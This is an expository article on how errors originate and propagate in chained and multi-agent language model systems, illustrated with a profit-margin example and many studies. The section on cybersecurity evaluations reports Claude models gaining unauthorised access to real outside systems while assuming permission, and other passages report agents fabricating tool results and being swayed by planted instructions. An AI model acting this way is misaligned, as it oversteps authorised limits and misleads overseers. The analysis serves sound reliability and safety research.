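# Where Errors Come From in Chained Language Model Systems

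## Chained systems and the four kinds of error

A chained system is a set of components that work on one task, with some components using the outputs of others as inputs. At least one component is a large language model, a program that responds to text with text. Developers build such systems for work that a single request to a model handles badly, such as analysing a company's accounts or repairing a large piece of software. When the final answer is wrong, it seldom shows where the error began. The last model in the chain may have made a mistake, or it may have correctly processed a figure that was already wrong. An engineer who cannot tell which happened is likely to repair the wrong part.

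Wu, Terry and Cai (2021), in *AI Chains*, defined chaining as splitting a complex task into steps that separate runs of a model can complete, with earlier outputs used as input to later steps. One of their examples turns blunt feedback on a presentation into something friendlier and more useful. A single request to the model produced an impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for the presenter's three problems. The chain did better by listing the problems in one step, proposing remedies for each in the next, and writing the paragraph in the last. In a study with 20 participants, chaining gave better results about 82% of the time.

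Splitting the work also creates new places for errors. After pilot sessions with engineers and designers, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) warned in *PromptChainer* that a small edit to one prompt might break the whole chain by making a step return a numbered list where the next step expects short phrases. They also warned that one poor output could cause cascading errors.

Those early chains were mostly pipelines, in which a person sets the steps in advance. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, where code fixes the path through models and tools, from agents, where the model directs the process and chooses its tools. In an orchestrated team, a central model divides the task, assigns the parts to worker models and combines their results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and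 colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, and merged their files into a common repository. The word "chain" describes this arrangement poorly, since a note in the database could become any other agent's input, but the definition still fits and mistakes are still hard to trace. The team did have a grader that mechanically checked each submitted proof, which few other tasks allow.

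### Component, harness, trace and contract

A much smaller system is enough to define the terms. Suppose an investment firm wants a company's profit margin. A retriever, a program that fetches documents, supplies the company's annual filing. One model extracts the revenue, 400 million, and another extracts the costs, 300 million. An analyst model computes the margin as (400 − 300) / 400 = 25%. A checker model repeats the arithmetic on the analyst's figures and approves the result, which then goes to the user.

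Each of these is a component, meaning anything in the chain that turns an input into an output. A component need not be a separate agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the planning, orchestration and tool-use modules inside a single agent as components because they make distinct decisions. By the same reasoning, one model could fill all four roles in the margin example and still count as four components.

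The code between the models is a component too, and an easy one to overlook. Developers call it the harness. It builds each model's input, runs the tools and returns the final answer; *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, includes among its duties the choice of which observations reach the model at all. A stricter definition comes from de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*: the code must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools, manage what enters the model's context, and include at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience. A fixed pipeline fails that test because it has no loop. For tracing errors the test is too narrow. The lines of code that paste the extractor's number into the analyst's prompt can lose a digit whether or not a loop surrounds them, so the broader sense is the useful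 one. (An evaluation harness, which runs a system against test tasks and grades the results, is a different thing.)

A trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run. Chen and colleagues record step *t* as a tuple of the input *x<sub>t</sub>*, the output *y<sub>t</sub>*, the component *a(t)* that acted, and identifiers for the step and the agent. Many logs keep only the outputs. Who&When, a public benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs, omits the inputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from what remained.

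The last term, contract, means what a component must deliver given the input it received. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) divides a contract into an assumption about what the environment supplies and a guarantee about what the agent then does. In its example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent then issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

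Contracts in real systems are rarely this clear. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. For each one, a model that never saw the code inferred the required constraints from a functional description, and the researchers compared these with the constraints the program implemented. The programs left 63% of the required constraints unmet, and only 5.3% of the call sites satisfied their whole contract. For 67% of the constraints that programs placed in the request to the model, no code verified compliance. An investigator may therefore have to reconstruct a component's contract before checking whether the component met it, and another investigator may reconstruct it differently.

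### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are often confused in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, a wording that reflects the judgement involved in naming a cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to language models, defining a fault as a candidate cause, an error as a deviation in state, and a failure as a violation of the specification.

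One of their cases shows how much a fault, an error and a failure can differ. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then clone the repository and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply, until the run ended with nothing cloned. The fault was the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. The error was its belief, carried from turn to turn, that the question had gone to Alex, and the failure was that the server never started.

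An error can also have no effect, because a later step overwrites the wrong value or the system never uses it. Whether an event is a fault, an error or a failure depends on which part of the system is under inspection. Suppose the revenue extractor passes 440 to the analyst when the filing has 400. The extractor has failed, and for the analyst the same event is an external fault. For the system as a whole it is still only an error, because the user has not yet received anything. Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation this way, with one component's failure becoming the next component's fault.

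### Four ways to get the margin wrong

Such deviations fall into four kinds of error, according to how they arise and how they move through the chain. In the simplest case, the filing is correct and the revenue extractor misreads 400 as 440. The analyst computes (440 − 300) / 440 = 31.8%, the checker finds no mistake in the arithmetic, and the user receives a wrong margin. The extractor has made an *introduced error*, which means that its output breaks its contract even though its input was sound and sufficient.

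Now suppose the extractor reads accurately, but the filing it receives is out of date and gives revenue as 440. The extractor copies the number and the user again receives 31.8%. This is an *inherited error*, a falsehood or defect that enters the system from outside, whether in a document, the user's brief, a tool result or stored memory. From the extractor's output onward, this run looks the same as the run with the misreading, so a log of outputs is not enough to tell them apart. If the trace includes the filing, a reader can compare it with the extractor's output to see whether the extractor misread it, but needs a newer filing to see that the old one is wrong.

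In both runs the analyst calculates correctly from 440. Its 31.8% is a *propagated error*, an output that is wrong only because the component relied on an earlier wrong output. The analyst is a carrier, meaning it passes on an error it did not create. The checker is also a carrier, because in this example its job is only to repeat the arithmetic, not to reopen the filing.

In the remaining case, both extractors report correct figures. The revenue extractor reports 400 million in euros, and the costs extractor reports 330 million in dollars, which is the same 300 million euros as before at 1.10 dollars to the euro. The instructions allow either currency, but the message format includes only bare numbers, so the analyst computes (400 − 330) / 400 = 17.5%. This is an *interaction error*: the joint result is wrong although every component met its contract on the input it received. Anthropic's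 *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar concern on a larger scale, that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into outcomes nobody wants. Interaction errors are easily confused with the "interaction faults" of Avižienis and colleagues, which include all faults from outside the system and so are closer to inherited errors.

### Questions that separate the kinds

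Two questions apply to any single component. Was its input sound? And did its output meet its contract, given that input?

| What happened | Was the input sound? | Did the output meet the contract? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor misreads 400 as 440 | Yes | No | Introduced |
| Extractor copies 440 from an outdated filing | No: the document is out of date | Yes | Inherited |
| Analyst computes 31.8% from 440 | No: an earlier output is wrong | Yes | Propagated |
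| Analyst combines euros with dollars | Nothing false, but the currencies are missing | Yes, for every component | Interaction |

The last question is whether the system as a whole failed even though every component met its contract. It has to come last because the same was true with the outdated filing, where the input was false. In the currency case, nothing false came in. The company did have revenue of 400 million euros and costs of 330 million dollars. A component can also receive bad input and mishandle it. The run then contains two errors, and the questions must be answered separately for each.

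The labels "introduced", "inherited" and "interaction" describe an error's origin, the point where a deviation first arose. "Propagated" describes the path from that origin to the symptom, the point where the failure became visible. The analyst's 31.8% is a propagated error whether the 440 came from an extraction mistake or an old document. A tally that listed propagation as a fourth origin would therefore count the same failure twice. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a taxonomy of communication faults between agents, similarly separates where a disturbance originates, what the receiving agent observes and what follows downstream.

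Errors also spread less predictably than the word "cascade" suggests. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes runs in which a downstream agent passes on an upstream error, corrects it, or replaces a correct upstream answer with a wrong one. If the checker had compared 440 with a correct filing, the extractor's misreading might not have led to a failure. A step also can't be labelled by its behaviour alone. The analyst applies the same formula in every run, but the step is harmless in one run and a carrier in another. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows the same behaviour to have different labels depending on what it affects. There is a separate dispute about which step to call the cause when several earlier steps contributed.

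### Where the system ends

All of these answers depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues define the boundary as the frontier between a system and its environment. In their account, each component is also a system with its own components, down to whatever level the investigator treats as atomic.

Whether a system introduced or inherited an error can depend on where its boundary is drawn, even for the same error in the same run. Suppose a newer filing was available when the retriever returned the outdated one. If the retriever is inside the boundary and its contract is to fetch the latest filing, the retriever introduced the error. If it is an outside service, the system inherited the error. The boundary can also be drawn around a smaller part of the system. If the extractor consists of scanning software and a model, and the scanner turned 400 into 440, the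 extractor as a whole introduced the error, but the model only relied on what it received.

The classification of the currency error depends just as much on how duties are assigned. The harness has broken its contract if it was responsible for converting all amounts into one currency, but if no component had that duty, the error belongs to the interaction. If the system boundary also includes the people who wrote the instructions, the error looks like what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault, where a service complies with its written description but is still unacceptable because the description was inadequate. They accept that failures in such cases can be "subjective and disputable". To limit such disputes in their own annotations, Wang and colleagues blame the brief only if it was defective from the start and the agent could not have known.

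Drawing the boundary around the agents alone can hide an event. Wang and colleagues scanned the Who&When runs and found that in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted ones, the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. An agent may well have made an error earlier in those runs, but labels that can only identify an agent cannot record where the final answer came from.

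The classification is still not arbitrary, because the questions have definite answers once the boundary and the contracts are fixed, even if a poor trace hides those answers. The choice of boundary can depend on the purpose. Chen and colleagues treat attribution as a developer's task whose purpose is repair, which favours drawing the boundary around whatever the developer can change. A firm that rents its retriever from a supplier cannot fix the retriever, so "inherited" is the useful label for that firm, and it suggests a date check on incoming filings. The supplier, looking at the same run, should label the error "introduced" and fix the search.

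## Errors a model introduces and errors it inherits

Once an investigator has decided what counts as part of the system, whether an error is introduced or inherited depends on whether the component's input was sound and sufficient. An input is sound if it contains nothing false or defective that bears on the task, and sufficient if it contains what the component needs to meet its contract. If the input fails either condition because of material from outside the system, the resulting error is at least partly inherited.

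An accurate input can still fail to answer the question. For example, an outside search service might return a company's accurate 2024 filing when the user asked about 2025. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) split a statement into a scope (which entity, time or place) and a value. The statement is true if the value is right for its scope, and in scope if the question asks about that scope. They tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly without any document. When they added a true statement about the wrong scope, the models switched to the wrong value 29.3% of the time.

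Those statements specified their scope, and "insufficient information" was one of the answer options. A component in that position can still respond correctly by saying that the document doesn't cover the question. If its contract allows that response, the input was sufficient, and a confident wrong figure is an error the component introduced, even though a better document would have prevented it.

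### What goes wrong on each side

In Wang and colleagues' protocol, annotators label the first error in each failed run by kind. Annotators in a pilot disagreed on the kind, so Wang and colleagues added a short decision tree for choosing it. They do not divide the kinds into introduced and inherited errors, but most of the definitions clearly fit one or the other.

| Kind | Definition | Example from the margin calculation | Side |
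|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | A wrong choice despite adequate information | The analyst divides profit by costs | Introduced |
| Fabrication | Asserting a fact or result nobody observed | The extractor finds no revenue figure and supplies 440 | Introduced |
| Integration | Misreading or dropping something in the input | The extractor reads 400 as 440 | Introduced |
| Specification | A brief that was defective from the start, where the agent could not have known | The user names the wrong company | Inherited |
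| Interface | A fault in a tool or the connection to it | A rented file converter drops a digit | Inherited, if the tool is outside the boundary |
| Environment | A fault in an external system | The public register serves an outdated filing | Inherited |

A seventh kind, coordination, covers faulty handoffs between agents. Wrong decisions were the most common kind in their sample.

The sub-kinds matter because they need different repairs. Some agents in the sample passed a tool a placeholder, such as an unfilled access key for a map service, and the tool then reported success. A rule against storing any claim without a source would catch many fabrications but miss a misread number, because that number has a source. The labels are less certain than they appear in the table. A language model assigned them, no human annotators checked their consistency, and Wang and colleagues expect that a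 human check would change some of them.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, but classifies an error by what it contradicts: the task instruction, the earlier history of the run, or another part of the same step. A separate category, "environment anomaly", covers cases where the agent acted reasonably and the environment responded abnormally. The method accepts an error only if the investigator can quote both the wrong statement and what it contradicts. This works well for misreadings, but it would miss an outdated filing that the extractor copied faithfully, because nothing in the run contradicts the filing.

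An error counts as the brief's fault only if the agent could not have detected the defect in the brief. Suppose a user asks for the margin of "Northfield", meaning Northfield Holdings, and the only filing available belongs to Northfield Foods. If nothing reveals the mismatch, the brief is at fault. But if the brief also gives a registration number that differs from the one in the filing, the agent could have noticed, and the error is one of integration or decision. Without this condition, annotators could blame the brief for the many failures that a clearer brief would have prevented. The drawback is that annotators must judge how much checking or asking to expect of the agent.

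### How bad material gets in

A model inherits errors most directly from the user's request. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a study of how models handle documents that change over time, planted false values in questions. Without a document, models adopted the planted value 65% of the time and gave the authoritative one 14% of the time. They gave the authoritative value 66% of the time with a correct document in the prompt and 50% of the time with retrieval.

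Retrieved documents can be false. In an experiment by Wang, Chu and colleagues, a false statement about the right scope led models to give the wrong value on 75.4% of the questions they could answer unaided. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning mode off, so the figure may overstate the problem for stronger models.

Errors in tool results also affect frontier models. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search, a sub-agent that summarised documents and a program that ran code, then altered only the part of each result that bore on the answer. When the false content was plausible, the models carried it into their final answers in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code executor. Some of this reliance is desirable, because tools exist to supply what a model doesn't know, so the researchers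 also calculated the rates for only the items that a model had answered correctly without the tool. These were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted roughly half of the plausible false search results.

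Memory brings in statements from earlier runs. If the extractor misread 400 as 440 last week and saved the wrong number to a notes file, it introduced an error in that run, and today's run inherits it. An investigator who looks only at today's trace will see that the number was copied correctly from the notes.

Planted instructions are different because they need not contain anything false. A web page might include a command addressed to any agent that reads it, and the problem is that the page has no authority to give orders. For Wang and colleagues, a run keeps its integrity only if injected content gains no authority over the agent's actions. Authority also matters when the planted material is a rule. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models pseudoscientific rules with several worked examples, then asked for the answer that holds in reality. The wording hinted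 that the rule was, for instance, somebody's personal theory. Among answers that followed either reality or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's followed reality 55.1% of the time, and those of the other five leading models did so 13.6% to 44.8% of the time.

### The corrected-input test

These rates describe what models tend to do. To find the cause of one failure, an engineer can keep the component fixed, correct its input and rerun it several times. In the margin example, the engineer replaces the outdated filing with the current one and runs the extractor 20 times. If the extractor reports 400 every time, the old filing explains the error. If it keeps reporting 440, it is misreading the current filing, regardless of any problems with the old one.

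The original input needs the same number of runs, for comparison. Let *e(x)* be the share of runs on input *x* that end in the error. Then *e*(original) − *e*(corrected) is the part of the error rate due to the defect, and *e*(corrected) is the component's error rate on sound input. If the error occurs in 18 of 20 runs on the original input, it is inherited if it never occurs on the corrected input, and introduced by the component if it still occurs in 17 runs. If the counts are 18 and 6, the extractor has a problem of its own and the bad filing makes it worse.

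*MisleadQA* in effect runs this test on a large scale, because each false statement copies a true one and changes only the value. When given the true copy, the models answered 98.7% of the 959 questions correctly. When given the false copy, they followed it 75.4% of the time. Weak reading cannot explain that gap, so the falsity of the value must account for most of it.

Repeated runs are essential because language models vary from run to run, and an engineer who corrects one input, reruns the task once and sees a different ending learns very little. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tool calls of six models working on multi-step tasks. Without any fault, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. The effects of timeouts, renamed parameters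 and false values stayed within ordinary variation.

The test also requires the engineer to know the correct input and to change nothing else. If the replacement filing is also shorter or better formatted, that might explain any improvement. A fuller design swaps the component as well as the input.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Suppose the extractor receives both filings, the outdated one with 440 and the current one with 400, and reports 440. The false figure came from the input, but the input also contained the correct one. When Wang, Chu and colleagues gave models a true statement alongside a false one, the models still chose the false value 21.0% of the time. The rate was 38.1% when the false statement came first and 3.9% when it came second.

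Both orders contain the same information, so the falsehood alone can't explain the difference. This exposes a weakness in the corrected-input test. Deleting the outdated filing would probably remove the error, but moving it to second place might nearly remove it too, without correcting anything. The test shows that the output depended on the filing, but whether the extractor was right to rely on it depends on the contract. If the contract required the latest filing and both filings were dated, the extractor had enough information to choose correctly and introduced the error. If nothing indicated which filing to prefer, the extractor should have reported the conflict, and choosing either number without comment was wrong.

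A brief can be ambiguous, as when a user asks for "the margin" without saying whether that means gross or net. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, describes NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of unclear requests. When a request lacked a required value, models tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking. In the margin example, the corrected-input test would trace the error to the brief, since adding the missing word removes the error. Under the rule of Wang and colleagues, the brief would not be to blame, because the gap was visible and the agent could have known about it. The results differ because the test identifies a change that would have prevented the error, while the rule concerns who should have dealt with the gap. A component that cannot ask can at least state which margin it assumed. The brief is the origin when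 the ambiguity is invisible, for instance when the user's firm gives an ordinary word a special meaning.

The extractor may make errors when its input is very long, even if the input contains every fact it needs and nothing false. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often models made up answers to questions about entities that did not exist. With inputs of 32,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), 7 of 35 models kept the rate below 10%. At 200,000 tokens none did, and the best model made up answers to 10.25% of the questions. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a similar result for web agents, whose success rate fell from between 40% and 50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history, although the relevant information was still available to the model.

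Such an input is "sufficient" if the extractor's contract covers filings of that length, and in that case the extractor introduced the error. If the harness filled the prompt far beyond the range in which anyone had tested the model, the extractor's mistake is predictable and the better repair is in the harness. The corrected input would then be shorter, perhaps only the relevant page.

If the filing is correct and the brief is clear, but the extractor reads 400 as 440 in one run out of ten, the extractor has introduced the error. This is hard to show. A single rerun succeeds 90% of the time, so an engineer who happens to have reformatted the filing will probably see the error vanish and credit the new format. There is still a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) that five reruns will all be correct, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error even once. A firm might accept a component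 that is right nine times in ten, but the system still needs some way to catch the wrong outputs.

### Is failing to notice an error of its own?

Researchers disagree about whether a component that accepts bad input has itself made an error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu et al., 2026) judges each step in light of the user's query and everything that came before it. A step contributes to the failure if it contains a hallucination, makes a wrong tool call or fails to handle an earlier tool error, provided that no later step corrects the mistake and that the mistake affects the outcome. Under this definition, an agent can be at fault for ignoring a tool's error even if it did not cause that error.

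When a tool reports an error and the agent makes up a result, the agent seems to have introduced a new error on top of the one it inherited. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with injected tool faults ended with the agent confidently asserting a specific result it had never obtained. The agent could have met any sensible contract by reporting that the data were unavailable.

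Agents are less likely to notice a quiet fault than one that produces an error message. In Kraishan's experiments, agents treated a tool result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the test environments produced some genuine errors. The 58.8% figure therefore overstates how well agents detect quiet faults.

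There is good evidence that agents often could have done better with the information they had. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible, and in 32 of those the evidence was present when the error began. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. Yang and colleagues found reasoning traces that cast doubt on a tool's result, or even contained the correct answer, before the model gave the user a false answer without a warning. Such errors do not seem purely inherited.

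The objection to an unlimited duty to check inputs is that no error would then count as inherited. Any component could in principle recheck everything it receives, so it would be at fault for every bad document it read. Telling a model to be suspicious can also lower its accuracy. When Wang, Chu and colleagues told their models to use only applicable statements and to abstain if these were missing or in conflict, accuracy with a single true statement fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. A model's own knowledge is also not always more reliable than its input. A model is right to reject a search result about Laika that contradicts what it learned in training, but wrong to reject yesterday's election result for the same reason.

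A component's duty has to depend on the evidence it had, its means of checking that evidence, and what its contract required. An extractor that receives one plausible filing, with no conflicting evidence and no instruction to verify, has done its job by copying the number. An agent with access to the source data, however, can check. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a tool that attaches a plausible amount to the wrong shop while the source table still shows the right one. The agent may accept the amount without checking, check it against other bad evidence, or find the correct amount and still choose the wrong one. All of these can produce the same wrong answer, so only the trace can show whether the agent checked.

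Instructing a model to check results does not guarantee that it will. In Kraishan's trials, a prompt line asking agents to check each result made no difference to detection, but in trials by Yang and colleagues, verification instructions reduced the adoption of false results for all three tools. The tasks and wording differed, so both findings can be true.

### A false brief and discounted evidence

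A serious example of this dispute comes from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outside organisations. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error in a partner's test environment had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and called the models' false belief arguably reasonable, which would make the error mainly inherited.

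In September Anthropic revised the assessment of how the models had treated evidence that their brief was false. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Investigators showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, so it is hard to argue that it could not have known the systems were real.

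The investigators also ran something close to a corrected-input test. They restored the transcript to a chosen point, edited what the model saw and let it continue. At one decision point, hints that the surroundings were real raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 said they were real from about 11% to 88%, with no significant change in its actions. A line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the original course of action every time, although in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated alternative. Because the full correction removed the harmful action, the test points to the false brief as a cause. The model's failure to pause at the hints is its own error, since a careful agent would have paused.

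The balance between inherited and introduced error was different for other models in the same kind of test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. When given further proof that the company was real, it still engaged the target in 67% of continuations, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The false statement about the internet therefore explains little of this error. The brief was also incomplete, because the prompts did not say which systems were in scope, and the model filled the gap with an assumption of permission that it almost never questioned. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, tried to abandon its task once its target became unreachable. A second configuration error prevented this, and it tried seven more times.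 The harness accounts for more of that failure, although this model never questioned its authorisation either.

The edited continuations are imperfect evidence because they start partway through transcripts that already contain the model's earlier behaviour. Their results also depended on where the investigators placed a correction. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it was the last thing the model read, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic was also judging its own models and test arrangements, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

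Its September account names the configuration error as the proximate cause and the models' behaviour as a second failure that the error exposed. It also says the incidents would not have occurred in a properly isolated environment. That is probably true, but isolation would not have changed how Mythos 5 weighed the evidence it had.

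## Errors that travel downstream

When a component introduces or inherits an error, the error can reach every later component that uses its output, and it may look different at each one. In the margin example, the extractor misreads 400 as 440, and the error passes through two carriers, the analyst and the checker, before the symptom appears in the answer the user receives.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the start of such a path the propagation source, which in this example is the extractor. A later wrong step counts as a carrier unless it introduces a new error, substantially changes the old one, or makes a consequential decision about how the run continues. If the analyst received 440 and also divided by costs instead of revenue, it would carry the extractor's mistake and be the source of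 another. The propagation source may or may not be the cause of the failure.

Carriers can be hard to spot because a step can rely on a falsehood without repeating it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that an agent adopts a false claim if its output entails the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold with the claim removed or negated. By reporting "31.8%", the analyst adopts the false revenue figure without mentioning it. A checker that writes "the extractor reports 440, but the filing gives 400" does not adopt the figure, yet searching the log for "440" would flag the checker and might miss the analyst.

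### What a handoff does to an error

In the simplest case, a component copies a wrong value unchanged, and an investigator can trace it back through the log by eye.

A component may also transform the error. The analyst turns 440 into a margin of 31.8%, and a report writer might then turn that into "unusually profitable", which leaves no number to compare with the filing. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines pipelines in which each agent sees only the previous agent's text, not the source documents. Checking at the end of the pipeline only lowered the share of made-up claims that survived from 60.7% to 58.4%. The paper attributes this to earlier transformations, which had destroyed the information a checker would need.

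Amplification can mean that an error gets larger or that it spreads. Suppose a component misreads a firm's revenue of 400 as 440, which is 10% too high. If costs are 300, the calculated profit is 140 instead of 100, which is 40% too high. If the firm also uses the revenue figure for a tax estimate and a growth forecast, one misreading produces three wrong results. Both kinds can happen even when every later component works correctly.

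Sometimes a masked error persists without affecting the answer. Suppose the extractors report revenue of 440 and costs of 330, both 10% too high. The margin is still correct, at (440 − 330) / 440 = 25%. If somebody then fixes only the revenue, the margin drops to 17.5% and the system fails for the first time, apparently because of the fix. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, found that scientific agents often reached correct conclusions through flawed reasoning. A test that grades only final answers counts such runs as successes.

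Finally, a component may repair the error, which is much easier if it has other evidence of the correct answer. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's stored memory and compared the results with those after a harmless edit. The planted values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

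### The arithmetic of repair and harm

Repair has a counterpart: a component can spoil an input that was right. A simple formula combines the two. Let *e*(*k*) be the probability that the output of step *k* is wrong, *r* the chance that a step repairs a wrong input, and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. The output of step *k* is wrong if the step received a wrong input and failed to repair it, or received a right input and spoiled it. Adding the two probabilities gives

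*e*(*k*) = *e*(*k* − 1)(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*(*k* − 1))*h*

Suppose 20% of the first step's outputs are wrong, and each later step corrects a fraction *r* = 0.25 of wrong inputs and introduces errors into a fraction *h* = 0.02 of correct ones. The error rate *e* falls to 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.166 after one more step and to 0.141 after two. It approaches the level at which corrections and new errors balance, where *er* = (1 − *e*)*h*. Solving for *e* gives *h*/(*r* + *h*) = 0.02/0.27 = 0.074. If *r* and *h* are both 0.05, the rate rises from 0.20 to 0.23 after one step and approaches 0.5, regardless of the first step's error rate.

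An extra checking step lowers the error rate only if that rate is above the limit, *h*/(*r* + *h*). With *r* = 0.25 and *h* = 0.02, adding a checker lowers a 20% error rate but raises a 5% error rate to 5.65%.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same recurrence for accuracy and tested it on models that answered a question and then reconsidered their answer. They estimated the two rates from a single round of reconsideration and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fitted well across eight models and eight datasets.

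The formula assumes that *r* and *h* stay the same from step to step and depend only on whether the latest input is right. A second check must therefore be as likely to repair an error as the first, even if the first check missed it. The design of the experiment by Yang, Zhang and colleagues came close to meeting these assumptions, because the model received the same instruction each time and saw only its latest answer.

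A chain of different components has no such guarantee. Suppose two types of error are equally common, and each checker repairs half of the errors of the first type and none of the second. The first check repairs 25% of all errors, which lowers the error rate from 20% to 15%, ignoring harm. Two thirds of the remaining errors are now of the type that no checker repairs, so the next check lowers the rate only to 12.5%, while a constant *r* predicts 11.25%. The error rate can never fall below 10%. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, the probability that a made-up claim escaped rose from 24.6% at the first boundary between agents to 89.3% at the last, which is far from a constant *r*.

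### Repair and harm in a three-step pipeline

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured repair and harm at each step of a chain. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic sees both answers and gives the final answer. Barrak assigned three models to these roles in eight combinations and used 673 questions from three benchmarks: AGIEval (standardised exams), LogiQA (logic) and PythonIO (programming).

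The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude. Barrak calls the Claude model "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" when explaining the choice of models and "Claude Sonnet 4" in the price list and results, so it is unclear which one produced the figures. All three models are now old, and the method will stay useful longer than the rankings.

As the planner, Gemini was wrong on 7.35% of AGIEval questions, Claude on 13.43% and GPT-4o on 40.49%. Error rates were lower on PythonIO, ranging from 0.79% for Gemini to 11.02% for GPT-4o. On LogiQA, they ranged from 15.19% for Gemini to 28.62% for GPT-4o.

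Barrak also reports a repair rate and a harm rate for each model as executor and as critic. The highest repair rate is 10.01%, for Claude as executor, and Gemini's harm rate is 0.25% in both roles. The recurrence needs conditional rates, with *r* as the share of wrong inputs repaired and *h* as the share of right inputs harmed, so Barrak's figures can't be used in it directly. The two kinds of rate can differ a good deal. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), the baseline repair method broke 5.7% of all programs in one benchmark, which was 7.7% of the programs that had been right.

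Barrak's rates are shares of all items. Claude was the executor in three of the eight combinations, for a total of 3 × 263 = 789 AGIEval questions. 79/789 is 10.01%, and every other rate in the table also matches a whole number of cases out of 789 or 526, depending on how many combinations used the model in that role. So although Barrak describes the rates as aggregated across all experiments, they appear to cover only AGIEval.

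The totals confirm this. The planners made 377 errors on AGIEval. Subtracting the errors that the two later steps repaired and adding the ones they introduced gives 228 wrong final answers, which matches the number implied by the accuracies Barrak reports separately for the eight combinations. The conditional rates can then be calculated from the counts.

| All eight combinations, AGIEval | Executor | Critic |
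|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | 377 | 287 |
| Repaired | 101 (26.8%) | 78 (27.2%) |
| Right inputs | 1,727 | 1,817 |
| Spoiled | 11 (0.6%) | 19 (1.0%) |
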